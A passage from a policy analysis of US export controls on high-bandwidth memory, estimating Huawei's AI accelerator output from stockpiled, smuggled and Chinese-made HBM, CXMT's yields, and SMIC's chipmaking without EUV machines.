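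AI Frontiers also gives a total of 13 million but attributes them all to Samsung, with seven million in the final weeks and six million before. Epoch AI gives a figure of more than ten million, although its detailed calculation starts from 13 million. The three estimates are probably not independent. SemiAnalysis published the figures of seven million and 13 million months before the other two sources used them, so an error in its report could affect all three.

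Huawei's 910C uses eight stacks, so the estimates convert to finished chips as follows. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work.

| Estimate | Stacks | 910Cs if every package works | 910Cs if 80% work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's minimum | 10 million | 1.25 million | 1.0 million |
| Patel and colleagues, Samsung's direct sales | 11.4 million | 1.43 million | 1.14 million |
| Patel and colleagues, all sources; AI Frontiers | 13 million | 1.63 million | 1.3 million |

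Patel and colleagues estimate 1.6 million chips, as does AI Frontiers. That figure appears to leave out packaging losses. Epoch AI estimates one to two million. The upper end is possible only if some of the memory went into the older 910B, which needs half as much memory.

On any of these estimates, the stockpile held about enough memory for the dies that Huawei got from TSMC. A 910C has about 0.8 times the computing power of an H100, so the 1.3 million 910Cs that could be made from the memory and dies would equal about a million H100s. That is nearly two years of shipments at Huawei's rate in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia shipped the equivalent of about three million H100s in that quarter.

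Epoch AI also estimated how quickly Huawei used the memory. It assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, which took about 1.5 million and 6.1 million stacks, allowing for failed packages. That left 2.8 million stacks for 2026, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then raised that figure by 150,000, because memory smuggled in 2025 would have spared some of the stockpile.

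Under the same assumptions, without the four-week delay and the last seven million stacks it allowed, Huawei's share would have been 4.8 million stacks and would have run out during 2025. Huawei would have made about 560,000 fewer 910Cs. This may overstate the delay's effect, since Chinese buyers who expected no delay might have ordered more in advance.

### What the rule achieved

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that China would run short of foreign HBM by the end of the year, and that without more of it Huawei could not make even a million accelerators in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million accelerators. Half of those use slower memory instead of HBM, and about 510,000 of the 750,000 that use HBM depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign stacks. Patel and colleagues were therefore roughly right about HBM but underestimated how many accelerators Huawei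 would build without it.

Patel and colleagues also calculated that Huawei could have made more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the advanced logic dies that China could produce. That is an upper limit, because SMIC has other customers and also makes phone processors. But even a fraction of that number would be well above Huawei's current output, which suggests that the memory shortage has limited its production.

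China's negotiators seem to have thought so too. According to Patel and colleagues, they asked the US in trade talks to relax its HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. In November, Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer was yet producing HBM in volume. The rule did limit Huawei's production, but the stockpile delayed much of the effect by at least a year.

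### The warning period

Chinese buyers had far more than four weeks' notice. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the US was likely to restrict HBM, and by early August Chinese firms were stockpiling it. AI Frontiers counts nine months of official signals before the rule.

BIS said it set later compliance dates so that companies could classify their products and prepare. That is a fair reason to give time to a manufacturer with many products and plants in several countries. It is less convincing for the sales that mattered most, since Samsung hardly needed four weeks to find out that a buyer was Chinese or that a stack exceeded the density limit. BIS could have stopped sales to Chinese companies immediately and given everyone else until 31 December. The rule already treated the two groups differently in granting licences.

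The months before the announcement are harder to eliminate, because several US departments debated the controls and American officials wanted other governments to cooperate. CSIS found that the US had updated its chip controls only about once a year, while Chinese firms responded much faster. AI Frontiers recommends that the US give minimal notice in future, even if that means acting before all its allies agree. This would prevent some stockpiling, but an ally that learns of a rule at the last minute has less reason to help enforce it.

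BIS has since acted with less notice. It filed its rule on remote access and chip design for public inspection on 16 November 2026 and put it into effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule gave qualifying shipments already in transit a separate 30-day allowance, and gave data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence. None of the rule's main changes is specific to HBM. Its new licence requirement for data centres does not cover separate HBM stacks, and it keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

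### CXMT and the Entity List

Withholding HBM makes less sense if China can buy the machines to produce it. BIS added 140 organisations to the Entity List in December 2024, but not CXMT, which CSIS considered one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to advanced HBM. BIS listed the other, XMC, but allowed it to keep buying some older equipment. CSIS worried that XMC could buy machines for ordinary chips and later use them for HBM.

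The US probably spared CXMT for commercial and diplomatic reasons. CXMT was expanding from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, which made it a valuable customer for toolmakers. AI Frontiers attributes the decision to lobbying by Japan on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China. CSIS more cautiously cites an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government had argued strongly against listing CXMT, and suggests that Japan may have warned that it would keep approving sales whatever the US did. In that case, American toolmakers would have lost business if CXMT had been listed, but CXMT would not have lost much equipment.

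BIS reportedly considered adding CXMT in May 2025 but seems to have dropped the idea during the trade talks with China. CXMT was still absent in February 2026, when AI Frontiers called for its inclusion. In June the Pentagon put CXMT back on its separate list of Chinese military companies, according to DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026). Sherri Wang reported in August that CXMT had sued to get off that list (*CXMT's global DRAM push runs into US curbs*, 2026). The Pentagon's list restricts business with the US military but does not stop a toolmaker from selling to CXMT.

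Adding CXMT to the Entity List now would achieve less than it would have in 2024. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that found CXMT had probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027. A listing would mainly affect CXMT's expansion after that, along with any machines that need American parts or servicing before then.

### Enforcement

A tighter definition of HBM would do little to stop companies from diverting memory illegally, so AI Frontiers also proposes stronger enforcement. It recommends that BIS tell packaging companies which orders to treat as suspicious, and investigate whether Taiwanese or South Korean companies knowingly broke the rules. It also supports a $303 million budget for BIS, 60% more than before, and rewards for people who report violations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in April 2025, would fund such rewards from the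 penalties.

The rewards may be especially useful for HBM because so few companies make and package it. Employees who handle large orders are likely to notice when the stated use makes no sense, while BIS has only a few hundred people to oversee all the exports it regulates.

### Hybrid-bonding machines

The last main gap that critics see in the controls concerns memory that China cannot yet make. HBM makers have generally joined the dies in a stack with tiny bumps of solder. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads on the dies directly, which allows more connections and makes the stack thinner. AI Frontiers predicts that hybrid bonding will be essential for future generations of HBM and says the US should consider controls on hybrid-bonding machines before China needs them in large numbers.

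Epoch AI finds that the export controls don't cover several of the necessary machines, including those that bond whole wafers or single dies and those that check their alignment. A likely reason is that the 2024 rule focused on the HBM of the time, which didn't need them. Another likely reason is that the US would need help from other governments to restrict these machines. Applied Materials is American, but the Dutch company Besi leads the market for machines that bond single dies, and Austria's EV Group is an important supplier of wafer bonders.

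A control on these machines would do little to limit the HBM that China can make in the next year or two, and it would immediately reduce European firms' sales. But if governments wait until Chinese memory makers depend on hybrid bonding, those companies will have had time to stockpile the machines, as they did with HBM. They may have started already. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half. Besi's figures don't show how many of those machines were for memory, and Huawei also wants hybrid bonding for stacking logic dies.

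## Whether Chinese memory, or chips without HBM, can fill the gap

Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stock of foreign HBM in 2026. After that, Huawei will need Chinese-made HBM, smuggled HBM, or accelerators that work without it. If any of these could support the production of millions of AI chips a year, HBM would stop being a chokepoint for China, even if Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron agreed to withhold theirs.

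### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities by about the end of August 2026, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Nvidia's H200 uses this generation of memory, and the three established makers have since moved on to HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes this as risk production, in which a factory starts making a chip before it has fully proved the process. Two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, were testing the memory with their processors and could use it in products in 2027.

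*CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) cites a late-October Reuters report in which two unnamed sources put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One source said CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E in tests. CXMT's memory will probably also cost more than comparable foreign memory, but Chinese designers have few alternatives. HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, and in September Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers raised their accelerator prices by 20% to 50%.

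On 5 December the bank Morgan Stanley told clients that CXMT had started mass-producing HBM in November with a yield of about 40%, according to 장 (2026), in *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*. If so, Downing's November report that no Chinese company was producing HBM in volume is out of date. But on 3 December the brokerage Nomura had estimated a yield of only about 25% after final testing. The two estimates may be for different points in production, which would make a large difference because HBM makers lose units at two stages.

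### How the losses multiply

A memory maker first produces DRAM dies on a wafer and tests them, then stacks the dies that work. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assumed that 35% of CXMT's dies would pass the first test and that 70% of the stacks built from them would work. They were modelling eight-die stacks of HBM3, which is easier to make than HBM3E. The share of dies that end up in a working stack is

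$$0.35 \times 0.70 = 0.245$$

or about a quarter, so CXMT would have to make more than 30 dies for every eight it could sell. Without the first test the result would be far worse. All eight dies in a stack would have to be good by luck, and at 35% each the chance of that is 0.35⁸, or about one in 4,400.

Yield falls as stacks get taller. If each added die carries the same risk, a 70% success rate for an eight-die stack means each die is added successfully about 95.6% of the time. A twelve-die stack would then succeed 59% of the time, and the overall yield would fall to about 20%. The real drop would probably be larger, because Wang and colleagues expect cracking, warping and heat stress to get worse as CXMT builds taller stacks.

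A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across. Ignoring waste at the edge, it has room for about 580 dies if each covers the same area as an HBM3E stack. The overall yield then determines how many eight-die stacks come out of it:

| Overall yield | Dies made for each working stack | Working stacks per wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Nomura) | 32 | 18 |
| 40% (Morgan Stanley) | 20 | 29 |
| 70% (SK Hynix) | 11 | 51 |

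The higher of the two December estimates therefore implies 60% more HBM from the same wafers than the lower one. A yield of 40% would also be a good start, since Samsung and SK Hynix managed only 10% to 20% when they began making HBM3E in 2024, according to 快科技's *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (2026). CXMT is aiming for 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited in 林's *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (2026). Even a 70% yield would less than triple the output per wafer from Nomura's 25%, so any larger increase has to come from using more wafers for HBM.

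### How many wafers CXMT gives to HBM

CXMT has plenty of wafers but uses few of them for HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of the 265,000 wafers it processed each month at the end of 2025 went to HBM. By the end of 2026, they expect it to process about 350,000 a month, not far short of Micron's 385,000, with 30,000 going to HBM. They forecast that the HBM figure will rise to 55,000 a month at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028, when CXMT would account for 12% of the wafers used for HBM worldwide.

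CXMT has probably been slow to start making HBM mainly because it can earn more from ordinary DRAM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as much memory as a wafer of CXMT's HBM, and the worldwide shortage that has left Chinese accelerator designers desperate for HBM has also made ordinary DRAM extremely profitable. CXMT had an operating margin of about 70% in the first quarter of 2026 while selling almost no HBM. The prospectus for its stock-market listing includes plans to spend 29.5 billion yuan on DRAM production and research, and does not mention HBM.

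CXMT also answers to the government, however. Funds owned by the city of Hefei paid for about 80% of the first phase of its first factory, and they kept their shares while the company ran up losses of 36.65 billion yuan. The forecast by Wang and colleagues already allows for government pressure to make more HBM, but Beijing could press harder. If CXMT gave 30% of its present wafers to HBM, it would reach the level forecast for 2028 two years early. It would still have to stack the dies, and 장 reports that CXMT's 17.1-billion-yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

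The lack of EUV machines is less of a problem for CXMT than for SMIC. Micron made the equivalent of CXMT's next DRAM process without EUV, so CXMT could too, though Wang and colleagues expect lower yields and a harder start.

### XMC, Huawei and others

XMC, the other Chinese company that CSIS thought could make advanced HBM, is much smaller. Epoch AI assumes that it makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. Two other DRAM makers, JHICC and Swaysure, will probably have meaningful HBM capacity by 2030.

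Huawei is also designing its own HBM. In February 2027 it will present a custom stack with 4,096 data connections, twice as many as HBM4, at a leading chip design conference, according to the draft programme described in *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026). The programme doesn't give the speed of each connection, so the bandwidth is unknown. The conference requires measurements from real silicon, but the product doesn't have to be in mass production (李, 2026, *华为、长鑫靠近先进存储核心地带，向三星、SK海力士发起挑战*). It is also unclear whether the design is meant for Huawei's Ascend accelerators.

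Yield may be a particular difficulty for this design, because Huawei joins five whole wafers by hybrid bonding before cutting them into stacks, so it cannot discard the bad dies first. If 90% of the dies on each wafer worked, 59% of the stacks would. At the 35% assumed for CXMT's HBM dies, only about one stack in 190 would work unless spare circuits compensated for the faults. China does have experience with the technique, since the Chinese memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers to make flash memory. 林 cites Korean reports that Samsung and SK Hynix have licensed YMTC's method.

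### Where Huawei's 2026 chips get their memory

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It added up the memory available from each source and worked out which chip could use it. Samsung's old HBM2E stacks, for example, suit the Ascend 910C but not the newer 950DT, which needs four faster stacks of 24 gigabytes each. The last column of the table is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, about 0.8 H100-equivalents for a 910C and 0.5 for either version of the 950.

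| Accelerator | Source of memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory without HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled HBM, which lasted longer because of smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

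Over the same year Nvidia will make about 5.9 million accelerators, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range. The total of 1.5 million Huawei chips agrees with what the company expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

About 14% of Huawei's computing power in the table depends on Chinese HBM. About 43% depends on foreign HBM, most of it from a stockpile that Huawei can use only once. The other 43% comes from the 950PR, which doesn't use HBM, so avoiding HBM has so far filled more of the gap than China's HBM makers have.

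Huawei's chips probably do less useful work than these totals suggest, because its software is much less mature than Nvidia's. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips. One of its current systems links 384, while a comparable Nvidia rack links 72.

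Epoch AI separately estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two sites cannot confirm a national total, because companies differ in how far they concentrate their chips. But if Huawei's accelerator output were several times the model's estimate, Horinger would probably be closer to Colossus 2 in capacity.

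### A higher forecast for Chinese HBM

In February 2026, AI Frontiers gave a best guess that Chinese companies would make about seven million HBM "dies" during the year, enough for some 600,000 accelerators as fast as an H100. It assumed eight stacks per accelerator and that 70% of the packaged chips would work:

$$\frac{7{,}000{,}000 \times 0.7}{8} = 612{,}500$$

The sum works only if "dies" means complete stacks. Seven million single dies would make 875,000 eight-die stacks, enough for fewer than 80,000 accelerators.

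If the AI Frontiers figure refers to stacks, it is about four times as high as Epoch AI's forecast. The 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese memory in Epoch AI's model contain 960,000 stacks. Huawei receives a little over three-quarters of Chinese HBM in that model, so the national total would be about 1.2 million stacks in working accelerators, compared with 4.9 million in the AI Frontiers forecast.

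The lower figure now looks more plausible. At 18 working stacks per wafer, making seven million stacks in 2026 would take about 32,000 wafers a month all year. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 30,000 a month only at the end of the year. AI Frontiers made its estimate months before the reports of low yields and called it highly uncertain.

### The gap through 2028

For later years, Epoch AI estimates how many accelerators Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, excluding chips like the 950PR and any smuggled HBM stacks. It uses wafer figures from SemiAnalysis but assumes that CXMT reaches those rates only at the end of each year. It also allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing the accelerator. Together, these two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

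The model assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. Nvidia's share of the world's HBM falls from 52% to 44%. In the model, HBM is always the limit on Huawei's production, which requires SMIC and the packaging companies to have spare capacity. If they don't, the results are too high.

On these assumptions Huawei would make just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. Multiplying Nvidia's advantage in the amount of working HBM by its advantage in computing power per gigabyte gives the total gap:

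| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

The HBM gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its size in two years, as CXMT and XMC use more wafers and waste fewer of them. But the gap in computing power only halves, because Nvidia's processors improve much faster than Huawei's. By 2028, withholding HBM would therefore constrain Huawei much less than it does now, and the limits on its logic dies, which depend on foundries and lithography, would matter more.

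Morgan Stanley's estimate for 2027 also suggests a shortage. According to 林, the bank expects enough Chinese HBM3E that year for about 800,000 accelerators across all Chinese designers. More than four-fifths of the AI chips that China ships would have to use other memory.

### Large-scale smuggling and an optimistic 2030

Smuggled HBM could add a good deal to Huawei's output. In one Epoch AI scenario, Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as its Chinese suppliers provide, and its output rises to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. The memory would cost more than $40 billion even at a low price of $15 a gigabyte.

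A smaller flow of HBM to Chinese companies is quite likely. SemiAnalysis concluded in 2025 that one large diversion through Taiwan had ended, but Wang and colleagues, writing for the same firm in June 2026, believed that some Chinese companies were still getting HBM3. Some of it reportedly goes through foreign offices and partner companies. Other firms ship partly assembled modules that don't count as finished processors, and someone in China removes the memory and repackages it with a Chinese chip. The memory shortage makes diversion harder, because the three big makers can sell everything they produce to lawful customers.

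The optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China processes two million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. One estimate that Epoch AI cites puts China's total DRAM output at only 1.4 million wafers a month. The case also relies on guessed specifications for the Ascend 980, because Huawei hasn't published them. On these assumptions, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. Even if Nvidia's output didn't grow in the two years after 2028, it would still make about seven times as much as Huawei.

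But Nvidia's lead does little to reassure a government that worries about the absolute amount of computing power. Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 would be enough for 55,000 clusters of 16, the size at which the draft treaty discussed earlier would begin monitoring.

### What could overturn the forecast

Fairly large errors in the estimates for CXMT would not change the main result. If CXMT's yield and its number of HBM wafers in 2028 were both double what the model assumes, and SMIC could make enough processor dies to use the extra memory, Huawei's output would be about four times the model's estimate, or 4% of Nvidia's. Across Epoch AI's own uncertainty ranges, Nvidia's output remains more than 20 times Huawei's.

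The figures for Nvidia are a larger source of doubt. Early reports gave its planned Rubin Ultra accelerator a terabyte of memory, while more recent ones mention configurations as small as 192 gigabytes. The model uses 256 gigabytes. If each chip had a terabyte, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only about a quarter as many chips, and much of Nvidia's projected lead would disappear.

Huawei could also put less HBM on each accelerator, as Nvidia seems to be doing. Huawei would then get more computing power from each gigabyte of HBM but would need more logic dies from SMIC. A new kind of AI model that used less memory bandwidth would also help Huawei, though Nvidia would benefit too.

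The forecast also depends on counting only accelerators that have HBM. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, not memory, so a 950PR counts for as much as a 950DT. If Huawei made more 950PRs, its total would rise without any more HBM. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could make at most five million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were no obstacle. That is about four million H100-equivalents, or 17% of Nvidia's output that year. How useful those extra chips would be depends on what an accelerator can do without HBM.

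### Reading prompts with cheaper memory

An accelerator needs mostly arithmetic to process a prompt but mostly memory bandwidth to generate an answer, because it has to fetch the model's weights again for each token it generates.

The two versions of Huawei's Ascend 950 use the same logic dies. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has HBM and reaches 4 terabytes per second. The table applies their peak speeds to the 35-gigabyte model from the first section, serving one user who sends a 10,000-token prompt and gets a 1,000-token answer. It leaves out the work of rereading the conversation.

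| Task | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for the prompt | 0.7 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Fetching the weights once for the prompt | 0.02 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Fetching the weights 1,000 times for the answer | 22 seconds | 9 seconds |

The 950PR and 950DT process prompts equally fast, but the 950PR takes two and a half times as long to generate the answer. An operator can therefore use 950PRs to process prompts and pass the resulting key-value caches to 950DTs, which generate the answers. This reserves scarce HBM for the chips that need it most.

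According to 王, Huawei calls the 950PR's memory HiBL 1.0 and says it is high-bandwidth memory of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM used in phones. In a picture said to show the chip, what look like memory modules are too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities when production of the 950PR began in early 2026. CXMT may also have made a special memory for Huawei. American companies have a similar option in Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, which uses graphics memory and matches the 950PR's arithmetic speed and bandwidth.

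This reduces the leverage a government can get from controlling memory. The December 2024 rule doesn't cover LPDDR, whose bandwidth density is far below the limit. Restricting LPDDR would hurt makers of ordinary electronics because, unlike HBM, it is used in phones, and the restriction would not stop Huawei as long as CXMT can supply it.

But the 950PR only reduces the need for HBM, because other chips still have to generate the answers. A service that reads long documents and returns short summaries can make good use of 950PRs. A model that generates thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers mostly needs memory bandwidth. Huawei intends the 950DT for training as well as for generating text. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further chips with the 950PR's type of memory, though Epoch AI notes that a severe enough shortage could change those plans.

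### Keeping the model on the processor

A designer can also put the memory on the logic die, as Cerebras and Groq did in their early chips. This memory is usually static RAM (SRAM), which sits right next to the arithmetic units and is much faster than HBM. The designer then doesn't need to buy HBM or package it beside the processor. But SRAM takes up more space, because it normally uses six transistors to store one bit, while the DRAM in HBM uses one transistor and a capacitor.

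The 35-gigabyte model consists of 280 billion bits, so it would need about 1.7 trillion transistors for storage alone. At the density of SMIC's best mass-produced process, they would cover roughly 15,000 square millimetres, or about 18 dies of the largest size a lithography machine can print. SRAM packs more tightly than average logic, so the real number might be closer to ten, but those dies would hold only one copy of a fairly small model. The 43-gigabyte cache for a single very long conversation would need even more dies than the model. The four HBM stacks on one 96-gigabyte Ascend 950DT could hold both the model and the cache.

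Companies that can order from TSMC may find chips without HBM worthwhile when they need very fast answers, since they can spread a model over many chips. A Chinese designer using this approach would avoid the memory shortage but need many more advanced logic dies, which SMIC has to make without EUV machines.

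## Whether China can make advanced logic chips without EUV machines

Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies has largely run out, so it depends on SMIC for new ones, and it needs more of them when it designs around the HBM shortage. SMIC has to make them without EUV machines. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). SMIC instead prints its finest layers on immersion DUV machines, for which it still relies on ASML.

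### Why EUV is difficult

EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the light in an immersion DUV machine, as IEEE Spectrum's *EUV Lithography's Prospects Are Brightening* explains. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

In an EUV machine, lasers strike molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into a plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off EUV light. A large curved mirror collects the light and sends it through the rest of the machine. Getting enough light was the main obstacle for years, because each wafer needs a longer exposure when the source is dim. If a machine printed 200 wafers an hour with a 600-watt source, it would print about five with a 15-watt source.

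The mirrors waste most of the light. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of what reaches it, so after ten reflections

$$0.7^{10} \approx 0.03$$

or 3%, is left for the wafer. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers a few nanometres thick, and a small error in its shape would distort the pattern. Zeiss takes months to make one.

A light source is of little use to a factory unless it can run day and night. The laser has to hit 50,000 tin droplets a second, or more than four billion a day, while stray tin gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light.

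*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, a study from Georgetown University's CSET, dates the start of EUV research to 1981. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed only in 2019, after the company had spent billions of euros.

### Printing finer lines with older light

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is approximately

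$$R = k_1 \frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where *R* is the half-pitch, or half the distance from one line to the next, and *λ* is the wavelength. *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus onto the wafer. The factor *k*₁ depends on how well the factory controls everything else. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.28 is near the practical limit.

| Machine | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Finest half-pitch at *k*₁ = 0.28 |
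|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 40 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 11 nm |
| Newest EUV ("high-NA") | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

EUV light has a wavelength 14 times shorter than the light used in immersion machines, but a standard EUV machine prints lines only 3.5 times finer because its mirrors focus a much narrower cone of light. Immersion machines make up some of the difference with a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a numerical aperture above 1.

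The finest wires on a typical 7 nm chip have a half-pitch of about 20 nm, half the smallest half-pitch an immersion machine can print in one exposure. Factories get around this limit with multipatterning, which in its simplest version splits one layer between two masks. The factory prints and etches every second line with the first mask, coats the wafer again, and uses the second mask to print the missing lines in the gaps.

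The second set of lines has to be aligned with the first. ASML's best immersion machines can align one pattern with another to within 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. An error of that size would leave a gap of 17.5 nm on one side of a line and 22.5 nm on the other. With a less accurate machine, some lines would touch. ASML's latest standard EUV machine is accurate to 0.9 nm, TrendForce reports, and it often needs only one exposure, which leaves no second set of lines to align.

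Another version avoids most of the alignment problem. The factory prints a set of temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the lines so that only the film remains. Each printed line leaves two thinner ones, and repeating the process leaves four. But the film forms closed loops around the original lines, so the factory needs further exposures to cut the loops into separate wires.

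Each additional pass requires more coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and measurement. Three exposures occupy a lithography machine for three times as long as one, and the wafer spends more weeks in the factory. Defects also accumulate. If each extra pass ruined just 0.5% of the dies, 30 extra passes would ruin 14% of them. The extra time and defects explain why, according to Fortune (2026), most of the industry considers EUV necessary for mass production at 5 nm and below. They make production without EUV expensive, but they don't set a hard physical limit at 7 nm.

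### What SMIC can make

SMIC's best mass-produced process, N+3, reaches 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of TSMC's N3P. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to reach about 137 million. It also expects TSMC to introduce A16 by 2028 and A14 by 2029, which would keep TSMC's chips about twice as dense as SMIC's. SMIC could increase density further with DUV machines, but only by adding even more lithography passes.

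SMIC's capacity has grown faster than the transistor density of its chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of its output at 7 nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

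This expansion doesn't require many lithography machines. Assume that each wafer needs 50 immersion exposures and that a machine averages 150 an hour, including time lost to maintenance. One machine then completes 108,000 exposures in a 30-day month, and 60,000 wafers a month would need

$$\frac{60{,}000 \times 50}{108{,}000} \approx 28$$

machines. The real number could easily be twice that, but China has probably imported enough anyway. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML delivers about 130 immersion machines in a typical year and that China accounted for 41% of its system sales in 2024. If Chinese customers received the same share of the immersion machines, they got about 53 in that year alone. This is a crude guide, since the 41% is a share of revenue from all types of machine and many of the machines make older kinds of chips.

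Patel and colleagues consider ASML's older NXT:1980 lithography machines fully capable of making 7 nm logic, and probably of finer processes if a chipmaker is willing to bear the cost of low output and poor yields. In September 2025, ASML could still ship these models to China, including to some SMIC factories. Chinese companies also ordered years' worth of other equipment before new controls took effect.

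Yield is the weak point in China's effort to make advanced logic chips without EUV machines. SMIC has been pushing its ASML machines beyond what they were designed to do, often with low and inconsistent yields, according to the policy journal American Affairs.

### Why Huawei shrank its dies

SMIC's yields matter more for accelerators than for phone chips, because accelerator dies are much larger. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 square millimetres, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. Rearranging the yield formula from the first section gives the number of defects per square centimetre:

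$$D = \frac{-\ln(0.70)}{1.37} \approx 0.26$$

At that defect density, the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's 910C and the 400-square-millimetre dies in the Ascend 950 would have yields of

$$e^{-6.65 \times 0.26} \approx 18\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad e^{-4.00 \times 0.26} \approx 35\%$$

More copies of a smaller die also fit on a wafer. The next table leaves out waste at the wafer's edge and losses in packaging, and assumes that SMIC makes both dies equally well.

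| Per 300 mm wafer | 665 mm² dies (910C) | 400 mm² dies (Ascend 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 106 | 177 |
| Working dies | 19 | 62 |
| Accelerators, at two dies each | 9 | 31 |
| H100-equivalents | about 7.5 | about 16 |

The 950 is slower than the 910C, but SMIC would get about twice as much computing power from each wafer by making it instead. Smaller dies help most when there are many defects. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the smaller dies would yield only 1.3 times as much working silicon per wafer as the larger ones. At 0.5, they would yield nearly four times as much. But Huawei has to package and connect more of the smaller accelerators to get the same computing power.

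At the yields in the table, the accelerators Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need about 6,700 wafers a month, a ninth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. SMIC has other customers, and its real yields may be worse. But the calculation fits Patel and colleagues' conclusion that memory limits Huawei's output more than logic does.

### Stacking logic dies

Since SMIC cannot make transistors much smaller, Huawei plans to stack them. At a conference in Shanghai in May 2026, He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's chip business, announced a phone processor with two layers of logic (TechNode, 2026). Huawei calls the technique LogicFolding. It splits a circuit between two dies and joins them face to face by hybrid bonding, the method memory makers are adopting for HBM.

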